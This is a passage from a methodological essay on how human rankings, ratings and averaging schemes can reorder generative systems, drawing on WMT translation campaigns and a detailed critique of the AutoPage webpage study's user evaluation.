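| Independent rankings | W needed for a significant Friedman test | Critical difference in average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 2.35 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

With 20 rankings, two systems with average ranks of 3 and 5 are too close to tell apart. The test is strict because it covers all 28 pairs. If researchers choose a single pair before collecting any data, a gap of about 1.52 in average rank is enough.

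Random guesses pull the average ranks closer together, which makes real differences harder to detect. They do not increase false positives, because these tests already assume that equal systems end up in random order. Guesses do more harm if raters tend to rank the first output they see highest, so a study should shuffle the order of outputs for every group.

The numbers in the table apply only to independent rankings, and repeated rankings by the same person are not independent. Suppose 20 people each rank the outputs for ten papers, which gives 200 sheets. If each person's taste leads to the same order every time, the other 180 sheets add no information, and the critical difference is still 2.35. A researcher who used 0.74, the value for 200 independent rankings, would almost always find a "significant" difference between equally good systems.

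Real raters fall somewhere in between. If the ranks a person gives to the same system on different papers have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 sheets carry about as much information as 71 independent rankings, and the critical difference is about 1.24. Researchers seldom know this correlation in advance, but they can avoid needing it by averaging each person's ranks for each system, ranking those averages, and running both tests with N = 20. The critical difference is then 2.35, but real differences are easier to detect because each person's final order is based on ten papers instead of one.

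## What averaging does to the order of systems

Even with enough raters to rule out chance, the order of the systems can depend on how researchers turn rankings into averages. Suppose a rater ranks k outputs, and the best gets k points, the next k − 1, and so on down to 1. Each output then gets 1 point plus one for every output below it. Averaged over all the rankings, the number of outputs below a system's own is the sum of its win rates, so

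system average = 1 + the sum of the system's win rates against each of the others.

If three systems are ranked and the best gets 3 points, a system that beats one rival in 70% of rankings and the other in 40% averages 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.1 points. In the webpage study, eight pages received unique scores from 1 to 10, so a page also gains a point for each of the two unused numbers that falls below its score.

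Voting theorists call this method the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Voters rank the candidates, each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them, and the candidate with the most points wins. A well-known weakness is that the order of two candidates can depend on which other candidates are running.

### How a third system can change the winner

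Suppose 60% of raters rank three systems in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| System | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average with all three | Average without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 1.4 | – |

Adding C to the study moves B ahead of A into first place, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. B's average rises by one point because every rater ranks B above C. A's average rises by only 0.6 because 40% of raters rank A last. A finishes second even though most raters prefer it to each of the other systems.

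Adding a system changes the gap between the average scores of A and B by the difference between their win rates against the new system. A baseline that every rater puts last doesn't change the gap, because A and B both gain one point. A baseline that is usually poor but sometimes passable favours systems that seldom fail, since they beat it nearly every time. Researchers may want to reward reliability this way, but they should do so deliberately.

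Including several variants of one system can have a larger effect. In the example, C always ranks directly below B, as a stripped-down version of B might. Papers often test such versions to show that each component of a system is useful. If B's developers included one in the main ranking, B would move from second place to first. If a study compared A, B and six such versions, and every rater placed the six directly below B in any order, B would come first unless more than 87.5% of raters preferred A.

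Equally good copies would not have this effect. If raters could not tell C from B and had to guess their order, B would beat C only half the time, and A would lead by 2.2 to 1.9. Real variants don't always rank directly below the original, so the usual boost is probably smaller than in the example. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing variants separately. They can also publish the win rate for every pair of systems, so readers can calculate average ranks for any subset.

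Independent absolute ratings are safer because deleting C's ratings doesn't change the averages of A and B. However, raters might have rated A and B differently if they had never seen C.

### Steady systems and erratic ones

An average also doesn't show how much a system's rank varies. A system that always comes second out of three averages 2 points, and so does one that comes first half the time and last half the time. Each beats the other in half the rankings, and both have a median rank of second, so neither the win rate nor the median shows the difference.

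The steady and erratic systems differ in their shares of first, second and last places, and in the standard deviation of their points, which is 0 for the steady system and 1 for the erratic one. Explaining the variation requires breaking the rankings down by rater and by paper. If the same raters put the erratic system first for every paper, the raters have different tastes. If most raters put it first for the same papers and last for the others, the quality of its output varies.

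Someone who will publish the first page a system makes may prefer the steady system, but someone who can generate several pages and keep the best might do better with the erratic one, if its output varies between attempts.

### Turning ranks into points

The Borda count makes every step in the ranking worth one point, but researchers can choose other values. In *Capacity-Controlled Multi-View Stylization of 3D Gaussian Splatting*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a method for repainting a 3D scene in the style of a picture. Participants saw the results of six methods and picked the best three in order. First place earned 5 points, second place 3 and third place 2, and the other three methods got 1 each.

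With these points, a method that always comes second averages 3, and so does a method that comes first half the time and last half the time. The always-second method would win by 5 to 3.5 if the points fell in equal steps from 6 to 1, but the other would win easily if only first places counted. In the CAST study of animations, the order of the two rivals also depended on whether readers looked at first places or mean ranks.

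The right set of points depends on the purpose. Wen and colleagues' points make the step from first to second worth twice as much as the step from second to third, and they give the bottom three methods equal points. That suits a user who wants the best result and doesn't care which of the others is worst. Equal steps suit a user who also wants to avoid bad results, but they give the gap between fifth and sixth the same weight as the gap between first and second.

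The choice of points also affects how the results look. Wen and colleagues report each method's share of all the points, with 13 points per ranking. A method that always came first would therefore have a share of only 38.5%, and one that never reached the top three would still have 7.7%. Their own method's share for preserving scene content was 37.61%, which means it came first in about 95% of rankings, even though the share looks modest.

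The lead was smaller on style, at 32.22% against 25.04% for a rival called SGSST. Equal point steps between places would not have changed the winner. If the three unranked methods shared the points for the bottom three places, Wen and colleagues' method would average at least 5.19 and SGSST at most 5.13, whatever placings produced those shares. The order of the lower methods is less certain. Three rivals had almost identical shares for consistency between viewpoints (11.02%, 11.03% and 11.03%), and a different points scheme could rank them in any order.

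A team that sets the points for each place before collecting data cannot choose them afterward to favor its own system. If it also publishes how often each system took each place, readers can recompute the averages with other points.

### Disputes over ties in translation campaigns

Organisers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) have struggled with these choices since 2006. Each year, research teams submit translation systems for a shared test, and the organisers rank the systems using human judgements. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) describes a 2007 comparison by Callison-Burch and colleagues, who found that annotators took longer and agreed less when they gave Likert ratings than when they ranked translations.

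Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, analysed the rankings from 2010. Annotators ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking produced ten pairwise comparisons, and about 17% of all comparisons were ties. A system's official score was the share of its comparisons in which annotators judged it better than or equal to the other system, so a tie counted as a win for both.

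In the English-to-Czech translation test, the order of the systems CU-Bojar and PC-Trans depended on this rule. Bojar and colleagues report the first two rows of the table, and the last two follow from them.

| How to count ties | CU-Bojar | PC-Trans |
|---|---|---|
| As wins for both | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| As wins for neither | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| As half a win each | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| Leave them out | 56.7% | 56.6% |

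CU-Bojar tied in 20.6% of its comparisons and PC-Trans in only 12.7%. Each system had about 1,500 comparisons, which Bojar and colleagues think should be enough to rule out chance. They suggest PC-Trans tied less often because its translations looked different from the rest. It was a commercial system that its makers had tuned by hand for years, using different resources from its competitors.

Counting ties as wins therefore raises the scores of systems that resemble each other. In early results from 2011, four systems built with the same software scored above CU-TectoMT when ties counted as wins, and below it when they did not. Bojar and colleagues recommended leaving ties out. Doing so puts CU-Bojar and PC-Trans almost exactly level, which seems fair, since annotators who saw a difference preferred each of them about equally often. But it also discards evidence that two systems are equally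 good.

A ban on ties would have spared the organisers this dispute, but only by making annotators break the ties themselves.

### Orders with no clear winner

The campaigns had another problem that does not arise when every rater ranks every system. Annotators saw only five translations at a time, often from a field of more than 15 systems, so some systems were compared with strong ones more often than others were. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) gives an example with four systems in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats D. B wins two of its five comparisons because the other three are against A. C wins two of four. The official score would therefore put C above B, although B always beats C.

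Lopez checked 25 sets of rankings from 2010 and 2011 for cycles in the annotators' combined preferences. Only nine sets had none, and eight of those covered only a few systems. The ninth compared ten systems translating from English to Czech. One of them, CU-Mareček, beat every other system head to head but came third on the official score, much as A finished second in the example with three systems.

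Some of the cycles were probably due to chance. The worst case was French to English in 2010, with about two dozen systems and an average of only 28 comparisons per pair. Lopez looked for the order that contradicted the fewest judgements, and even that order went against the result for 24 pairs. But none of those results had a margin of more than six votes, and most had three or less. With so few comparisons, annotators could easily produce such margins for two equally good systems. Lopez concluded that there was no sensible way to rank all the systems, and a ranking that left close systems tied would have reflected the uncertainty better than a complete order.

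Across all 25 sets, Lopez's orders contradicted 396 votes, compared with 979 for leaving out ties, as Bojar and colleagues had proposed, 1,140 for the official score, and 1,215 for counting only wins. Lopez's method was bound to do best because it was designed to minimise this number. The comparison among the other three is fairer, and it gives some support to leaving ties out.

For 2012 and 2013, the organisers calculated each system's win rate against each opponent, excluding ties, and averaged those rates. This gives every opponent equal weight, however often the two systems were compared. Apart from the scale and the treatment of ties, this is still the Borda count, so the order still depended on which systems entered.

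### A model of skill

*Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) proposed replacing the averages with TrueSkill, a model developed to rate players on Microsoft's Xbox Live. TrueSkill estimates each system's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. When one system beats another, the winner's estimate rises and the loser's falls. The change is small if the stronger system wins, as expected, and large if the weaker one does. Changes also shrink as the estimates become more certain. A tie moves the two estimates closer together.

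TrueSkill accounts for each opponent's strength. It can also save work by selecting which systems to compare next. Comparing the best system with the worst adds little information, so the model mostly selects pairs with similar estimated skill. In tests on the 2013 data, Sakaguchi and colleagues found that TrueSkill predicted annotators' judgements better than win rates did, and the campaigns adopted it.

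However, TrueSkill places all the systems on a single line, and preferences don't always fit on one. In the example with A, B and C, it would have to put B far above C, because B always beats C. Raters slightly prefer A to both, but A cannot be just above B and just above C at once. If each pair were compared equally often, A would end up between B and C, so TrueSkill would also rank B first.

### The change to absolute scores

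In 2016, the WMT organisers tested Direct Assessment alongside ranking, and the following year it became the main format. Annotators see one translation at a time and use a slider to score it from 0 to 100. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, describes two weaknesses of ranking that Direct Assessment was meant to avoid. Rankings do not show how close the best system comes to a perfect translation, and a system's result can suffer if annotators often compare it with strong rivals.

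The two formats had also produced similar results. In *Direct Assessment*, a presentation from August 2016, Graham reported correlations between them for seven language pairs, ranging from 0.920 (Romanian to English) to 0.997 (Czech to English). Such high correlations make large reversals unlikely, but neighbouring systems can still change places, because the correlation depends mostly on the gaps between good and bad systems.

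Another reason was time. Graham estimated that ranking took about eight hours of annotation per system and Direct Assessment about two and a half. With Direct Assessment, crowd workers could also do all the scoring of translations into English, relieving the researchers who had been doing it. Direct Assessment found almost as many significant differences between systems as ranking did, though Graham warned that this comparison was unfair because identical translations had been merged in the ranking data but not in the Direct Assessment data.

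### Problems with standardised scores

Absolute scores brought back the problem of strict and lenient raters, since each annotator scored only some of the translations. The organisers dealt with this by standardising each annotator's scores, subtracting the annotator's average from each score and dividing the result by the standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 means one standard deviation above the annotator's own average.

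Converting each annotator's scores to z-scores works if every annotator's batch of translations is equally good. Otherwise, it corrects for differences in quality as if they were differences in strictness. In an example from Knowles, an annotator gives four translations 25, 50, 50 and 75, and a score of 50 becomes 0. If the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. The same translation can therefore get a higher or lower z-score just because of the other translations in the batch.

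At first this did little harm, because almost every batch of 100 translations included work from every system. In 2019 the organisers began showing annotators whole documents so they could judge each sentence in context. A batch then had room for only a few documents and often left out many systems.

Knowles tested the effect by removing some systems' scores from past campaigns, standardising the rest again, and checking whether the remaining systems changed places.

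| Scores removed | Order changed, separate sentences | Order changed, whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 rankings | 18 of 25 rankings |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of these changes were swaps between systems that did not differ significantly. But removing the human translations also changed which systems differed significantly in 12 of the 25 rankings with whole documents, and in 1 of the 21 with separate sentences. In the 2020 test of Chinese to English, VolcTrans was significantly better than all the other systems. When Knowles lowered the scores of the human translations to simulate worse translations, VolcTrans lost its significant lead and was no longer in first place.

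The uneven batches, combined with the standardising, had therefore made absolute scores depend on the other systems in the study almost as much as ranks do. Raw averages would not change when a system is removed, but they would keep the differences in annotators' strictness. Knowles suggests having annotators score every system on the same documents, which would deal with both problems. Knowles also suggests giving all annotators one shared set of translations, so that researchers can measure strictness separately from quality.

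### Absolute scores side by side

The campaigns have since added error marking to the overall score. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes Direct Assessment as fast and simple but less reliable than having experts classify every error. It introduced a compromise in which annotators mark each error as minor or major, without classifying it further, and then give the translation an overall score. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the 2025 campaign used this format for all but two of the language pairs that people judged. For those two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, annotators classified the errors in detail.

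WMT (2026) announced that its 2026 campaign would switch to "contrastive human evaluation", in which annotators see several translations of a text together. They still mark errors and score each translation separately, so two translations can get the same score. According to *In the Blind* (2026), which reanalysed the results, the campaign collected 102,060 annotations of translations by 48 systems.

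*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this format on English-to-Japanese translations. Professional translators scored nine systems and a human translator from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. The scale came with descriptions. For example, a score of 85 or more meant that the translation needed little or no proofreading. The researchers varied the number of translations on the screen from one to four.

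Showing annotators three translations at once worked best. They spent an average of 53.7 seconds on each passage, compared with 77.8 seconds when they saw one translation at a time. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation also fell from 20 points to 17. An earlier experiment by Song and colleagues suggested that translators judge shared errors more consistently when they see two translations together.

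Zouhar and colleagues checked whether seeing other translations on the same screen affected annotators' scores. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen. That is small compared with most gaps between the systems, but not all. With three translations on the screen, the top two systems were 0.6 points apart, and two others were only 0.1 points apart. The researchers chose the translations on each screen at random, which should spread the effect fairly evenly.

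Showing several translations at once may also have changed the order. The human translator came fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. The scores around those places were close, so the change could be chance. It could also mean that some strengths of the human translations were easier to notice next to the alternatives, just as the number of entries in Hsee's dictionaries was easier to judge when people saw the dictionaries side by side.

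The campaigns have thus returned to comparing translations side by side without returning to ranking them.

### How averaged Likert ratings can reverse a preference

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that averaging absolute ratings on a short Likert scale can put two systems in the wrong order, even if a rater judges every output perfectly. They assume the rater has an exact opinion of each output between 0 and 5 and rounds it up to a whole number.

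Suppose every output of system X is worth 3.9 to the rater, so every rating is a 4. Half of system Y's outputs are worth 3.1 and also get a 4. The other half are worth 4.1 and get a 5.

| System | True values | True average | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.9 every time | 3.9 | 4 every time | 4.0 |
| Y | 3.1 or 4.1, equally often | 3.6 | 4 or 5, equally often | 4.5 |

X is better by 0.3 on average, but Y leads by 0.5 in the ratings because rounding adds 0.9 to the score of each of Y's outputs and only 0.1 to each of X's. The order reverses whenever rounding favours the worse system by more than the true difference between the two averages. Rounding can't favour a system by more than one point, so only systems whose true averages are less than a point apart are at risk. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that such close averages are common, because new systems are often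 only slightly better than existing ones.

Ranking would not give the right order either. The rater would place X above Y's weaker outputs and below its stronger ones, so the systems would tie. X wins by larger margins than it loses by, but only the exact values show this.

The example is also an unusual case. If the quality of both systems' outputs varies over several points of the scale, rounding adds about half a point to each average, so its effect mostly cancels out when the averages are compared. A reversal is more likely when a system's outputs are all of similar quality, or when the scale has very few points. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, which makes the rounding negligible for raters who use all of its values. Many people do not, as Roitero found with the crowd workers who preferred multiples of ten.

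Averaging across raters can reverse the order of two systems even without rounding. Suppose two raters give X a 4 and Y a 3, and a third gives X a 1 and Y a 5. Two of the three prefer X, but Y has the higher average, 3.67 to 3. Y may be the right winner if the third rater really sees a much bigger difference than the others do, but X probably is if that rater just uses more of the scale. Average ranks would put X first.

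### Asking about whole systems

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also criticise pairwise choices because a system can win more than half its comparisons and still be the worse one to use if its few failures are disastrous. They propose asking raters about the systems directly. A rater reads several outputs from each system, labelled to show which come from the same system, and estimates the percentage chance that one system is the better writer. This lets raters decide how much an occasional failure matters.

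In an experiment, 90 crowd workers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. They rated the stories on a Likert scale from 1 to 5 and also compared the systems using the new method. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected five results: each of the three larger models would beat the next smaller one, people would beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model would be about equal. The new method produced all five, and the Likert ratings produced two.

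The ratings did better than that count suggests. They put the four models in the expected order, but they were not sensitive enough for two of the three gaps, 0.32 and 0.24 points, to be statistically significant. In the remaining mismatch, raters scored the largest model's stories significantly higher than the human ones, by 0.39 points. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky count this as an error because an earlier study had found that people could not tell such texts apart. But the earlier study used different stories and readers, and these raters may really have preferred the model's stories.

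With the new method, researchers don't have to choose points for ranks or average ratings of single outputs. Its drawback is that it measures how likely one system is to be better than another, not how much better it is.

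## One study that used both formats on the same systems

Ma and colleagues' test of AutoPage is one of the few studies that collected both unique scores and independent ratings for the same generative systems. In the main set-up, each of the eight systems received a paper and a layout template from a different paper's website, so that it could not copy content from the real page. Seven of the systems were single language models from 2025 or earlier. The eighth, AutoPage, uses separate agents to plan the page, write it and check it for errors. AutoPage can also take corrections from a person, but the team turned that feature off for the user study.

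When Ma and colleagues first posted the work in October 2025, their main reason for banning repeated scores was to prevent clustering. The 2026 conference version added the concerns about scale use and order effects, and the study with five-point ratings.

### Two sets of unique scores

The unique scores changed between the two versions. The published text gives four of the eight averages, and the other four appear only in a bar chart.

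| System | Unique scores, October 2025 | Unique scores, published 2026 | Five-point ratings, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPage | 7.16 | 7.66 | 3.91 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.93 | 6.07 | 3.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.79 | 6.87 | 3.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.31 | chart only | 3.31 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5.23 | chart only | 3.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.99 | chart only | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.97 | 3.45 | 2.73 |
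| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.03 | chart only | 2.55 |

Between the two versions, AutoPage's lead over its nearest rival grew from 0.23 points to 0.79, and Grok fell from second place to third. Both versions describe the same study, with 20 participants, groups of eight pages and the same instructions, and Ma and colleagues give no reason for the change in their description of it. They may have collected more scores, repeated the study or corrected a mistake. New webpages are a less likely cause, because the automatic scores for layout and appearance are identical in both versions for all eight systems.

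In the published results, Gemini leads Grok by 0.80 points on unique scores but trails by 0.04 on ratings. The format probably didn't cause this reversal, because Grok was already ahead of Gemini by 0.14 points on unique scores in the 2025 results. The 2025 unique scores put 27 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order as the ratings. The exception is GLM and gpt-oss, which were only 0.08 points apart.

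### The gaps on a common scale

A ten-point scale spans nine points from lowest score to highest, and a five-point scale spans four, so a one-point gap is a smaller share of the ten-point scale. Dividing each gap by the span of its scale makes the gaps roughly comparable.

| Gap, as a share of the scale | Unique scores, 2025 | Unique scores, 2026 | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPage over Gemini | 4% | 9% | 9% |
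| AutoPage over Grok | 3% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemini over Grok | −2% | 9% | −1% |
| AutoPage over GPT-4o mini | 35% | 47% | 30% |

AutoPage's lead over Gemini is the same in the published unique scores and the ratings, but its lead over Grok is more than twice as large in the unique scores. The gap between Gemini and Grok differs by about 10% of the scale between the two formats, and by just as much between the two versions of the unique scores.

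Rescaling cannot make the formats fully equivalent, because a rater has to spread eight unique scores over most of the scale, while ratings can stay close together. If Gemini and Grok always received consecutive scores, an average gap of 0.80 would mean that Gemini ranked higher on 90% of the sheets, though each preference could be very slight. If raters sometimes left other pages or unused numbers between the two, a smaller majority could produce the same gap.

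### Five qualities and one overall score

The ratings also measure something different from the unique scores. Students who gave unique scores judged each page as a whole, while participants in the other study rated five qualities separately. Ma and colleagues then averaged those five ratings.

| Quality | AutoPage | Grok | Gemini | GLM | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.90 | 3.59 | 3.63 | 3.89 | 3.18 |
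| Content | 3.89 | 3.68 | 3.54 | 3.68 | 3.09 |
| Correct display of images and other elements | 3.92 | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.34 | 2.41 |
| Layout | 3.93 | 3.54 | 3.51 | 3.14 | 2.52 |
| Appearance | 3.91 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.10 | 2.50 |

An equal-weight average may not match how people form an overall opinion. GLM would rank well below Gemini for someone who cares mostly about layout, but above it for someone who cares mostly about the text.

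Different weights cannot explain the published gap between Gemini and Grok, though. Gemini is ahead only on readability, by 0.04 points, and the two are level on appearance. No weighting of the five averages can give Gemini a lead of more than 0.04 points, or 1% of the scale, but its lead in the published unique scores is 9%. The rest of the gap must have another source. Raters may have noticed a quality missing from the list, or had a slight but consistent preference that the unique-score rule enlarged. The two sets of scores may also have come from different people looking at different pages.

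The separate ratings show where AutoPage's advantage lay. It was only 0.01 ahead of GLM on readability but at least 0.31 ahead of every rival on each of the three visual qualities. A single overall score would not show this difference, which matters to a team choosing between AutoPage and GLM for pages that are mostly text.

### Whether the pages were good enough to use

Because raters had to give each page a unique score, AutoPage's published average of 7.66 shows roughly how often its pages beat the competition. It does not show that raters considered the pages between "decent" (7) and "good" (8). The two unused numbers can add at most two points to a page's score, so AutoPage must have won between 67% and 95% of its comparisons with other pages. In the 2025 results, the range is 59% to 88%.

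GPT-4o mini's results show that the score descriptions can also mislead at the low end. Its unique-score average was 3.45, between the descriptions for 3 (most of the content is unreadable) and 4 (the page is so chaotic that the main content is hard to follow). Yet participants who could give any rating scored its pages 3.18 out of 5 for readability and 3.09 for content, slightly above the middle of the scale. The pages had real visual problems, with ratings of about 2.5 for layout and appearance, but people could apparently read them. The unique score was low mainly because most of the other pages were better.

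The five-point ratings are a better but imperfect guide to quality. AutoPage scored 3.91, close to a 4, but Ma and colleagues do not define the points on that scale as they did for the ten-point one. A 4 could therefore mean "publish it as it is" to one participant and "good for a machine" to another. Ma and colleagues also did not ask participants whether they would put the page online.

The average ratings do not show the clustering near the top of the scale that forcing unique scores is partly meant to prevent. They run from 2.55 to 3.91, more than a third of the scale, and the best system is over a point below the maximum. Individual ratings could still have clustered on 3 and 4, and a count of how often participants gave each rating would show whether they did.

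### What the margins of error mean

Ma and colleagues print a ± value beside every rating but do not define it. It cannot be the standard deviation of individual whole-number ratings. GLM's average for content is printed as 3.68 ± 0.25, but whole-number ratings with that average have a standard deviation of at least 0.47, the value when every rating is a 3 or a 4. The ± value may instead be the spread of participants' averages, or a margin of error.

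How much confidence AutoPage's lead deserves depends on what the ± values mean. Assuming the averages are independent, its lead of 0.33 over Grok is about 2.5 standard errors if the ± values are 95% margins, which is significant for a single comparison. If the ± values are standard errors, the lead is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. Gemini and Grok are too close to separate in either case. Their 0.04 gap is no bigger than an apparent error in the table, where the five averages for gpt-oss have a mean of 3.35 but the printed figure is 3.31.

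The ± values for the averages are also surprisingly small. A strict participant should mark a page down on all five qualities and a lenient one should mark it up, so the average would vary nearly as much from person to person as each quality does. AutoPage's ± values for single qualities run from 0.22 to 0.26, but the one for its average is 0.10, almost exactly what five unrelated ratings would produce. The other systems are similar. Either these participants hardly differed in strictness, which would undermine a main reason for using unique scores, or the team calculated the ± values in a way that hides such differences.

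In the published chart, the error bars for the unique scores show 95% confidence intervals. Ma and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the intervals, including whether they treated each sheet or each student as one data point. Treating sheets as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

A significance test can treat each student's average gap between AutoPage and its closest rival as one data point. With 20 students, the published lead of 0.79 is significant if those gaps have a standard deviation below about 1.7. For the 0.23 lead in the 2025 version, the limit is about 0.5. Students who ranked ten groups at random would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1, and real differences in taste would add to it. The published lead could therefore be significant, but the earlier one almost certainly was not.

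### How far the agreement supports the unique scores

Ma and colleagues conclude from the similar results that forced choice "faithfully captures human preferences" and that AutoPage's advantage does not depend on the format. The second claim has more support, because AutoPage finished first in both sets of unique scores and on all five rated qualities. The ban on repeated scores is unlikely to have produced that by itself.

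A similar order is not enough to support the first claim. GPT-4o mini and Llama were far behind under both formats, and almost any method would put them near the bottom. Most of the 28 pairs involve gaps that large, so high agreement was likely even if students guessed between similar pages. Two formats can also agree on the order while differing greatly on the levels, as in the General Social Survey. The close pairs are the hard cases, and the published results disagree on the only one for which the text gives both figures.

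Agreement also depends on who took part. Ma and colleagues do not report how many people gave the five-point ratings, whether they were the same 20 students, or whether they rated the same pages. Students who had already ranked the pages might have remembered their favourites and rated them accordingly, which would make the formats agree for a reason unrelated to accuracy. If the raters were new, any difference in the results could come from the people as well as the formats. It is also unclear whether the raters saw pages one at a time or side by side.

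A team can avoid some of these problems by asking the same questions in both formats. *Wyvern* (2026) takes this approach to evaluate a system that writes illustrated technical reports. Each of 27 volunteers from computing systems research compared two reports on a topic they had chosen, one by Wyvern and one by another method. They also graded a single report on the same criteria, such as structure, coverage and usefulness, so a disagreement between the formats could not come from a change of criteria. However, the study was too small to reveal much disagreement. It had nine comparisons with each rival method, and a system would have to win eight for a significant result.

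Automatic scores for the AutoPage results agree with people's judgements much less than the two human formats agree with each other. An AI judge gave GPT-4o mini's pages 2.71 out of 5 for appearance and Gemini's 2.48. People gave them 2.50 and 3.60, and Gemini was also far ahead in the unique scores. Across the data that Ma and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between automatic and human judgements was 0.69 for readability but only 0.22 for appearance. The human studies therefore added information that was missing from the automatic scores, even if the exact margins between systems in the human studies are uncertain.

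### Details that would change the interpretation

Ma and colleagues also don't report how many papers each student judged, only that the task took about two hours. In that time, a student who spent one minute on each page would finish 15 groups, and one who spent three minutes would finish five. Either pace left little time to read the papers, so judgements of content probably depended on whether a page seemed clear and complete. The automatic tests used about 100 papers, but it is unclear how many of them the students saw or whether all 20 students saw the same ones.

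The user study also leaves open which language model AutoPage ran on, since it lists only "AutoPage" and the team built versions with Qwen, GPT-4o mini and Gemini, and later with GPT-5 mini. If it ran on Gemini, the 0.79-point gap between AutoPage and Gemini measures what the extra agents add to the same model. If it ran on GPT-4o mini, that gap is 4.21 points, and the agents turned one of the weakest systems into the best. Gemini seems more likely, because the automatic scores for an unlabelled AutoPage elsewhere in the paper match those of the Gemini version. In that case, the group included a stripped-down version of the winner, which can raise the winner's average relative to the other systems.

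Ma and colleagues both developed AutoPage and ran the study. This is normal in the field and isn't evidence of bias, but it makes precautions more important. They do not mention hiding the systems' names or shuffling the order of the pages. If students could recognise AutoPage, or if it always appeared in the same position, the results from both formats could be biased towards it, and agreement between them would not rule this out.

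*WebViSE* (2026) compared websites that models had made with and without a collection of design skills drawn from the web. Four evaluators judged 350 pairs in random order, without knowing which website was made with the skills, and could answer "no preference". Only one evaluator judged each pair, so the study cannot show whether evaluators would have agreed.

The most useful comparison is *LandingAgent* (2026), because that system also turns papers into webpages. In that study, 23 participants compared pairs of pages side by side, with the left and right positions shuffled for each person and question. They chose the better page or declared a tie on five criteria, giving 230 answers per criterion. Depending on the criterion, they preferred LandingAgent's pages 56–65% of the time and the baseline's 21–30%, and the rest were ties. All five differences were significant in a mixed-effects model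 after correction for testing five criteria.

LandingAgent has only ten comparisons per criterion, so its results may not extend to many other papers. But they show how often people had no preference and how many answers each percentage is based on, which the AutoPage averages don't.

### What the study establishes

The AutoPage study provides reasonable evidence that its participants, on average, liked AutoPage's pages more than those of seven language models from 2025 or earlier. In the ratings, AutoPage's main strength was visual, and its pages scored just under 4 out of 5. The size of its lead over the best rivals and the order of Gemini and Grok are uncertain. The results cannot show whether the unique scores measured preferences better than the ratings did, because the two studies asked different questions and may have involved different people.

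Most of the missing evidence probably exists already. A spreadsheet with one row for each score, listing the student's anonymous code, the paper, the system and the page's position on the screen, would let readers calculate win rates, shares of first places, agreement between students and proper margins of error. A short note could explain why the averages changed and which model AutoPage used. Some of these details already have a place in the checklist that Association for Computational Linguistics conferences now publish with each accepted paper. The checklist covers data collection and annotation, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

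If the same students rated and ranked the same pages, researchers could also use the two sets of data to answer the question the averages leave open. For pairs of pages that students had rated equally, they could check whether most students ranked the same page higher, as they would if the five-point scale had hidden a shared preference. If the order split evenly, having the same students rank some of the groups again would help separate guesses from differences in taste.
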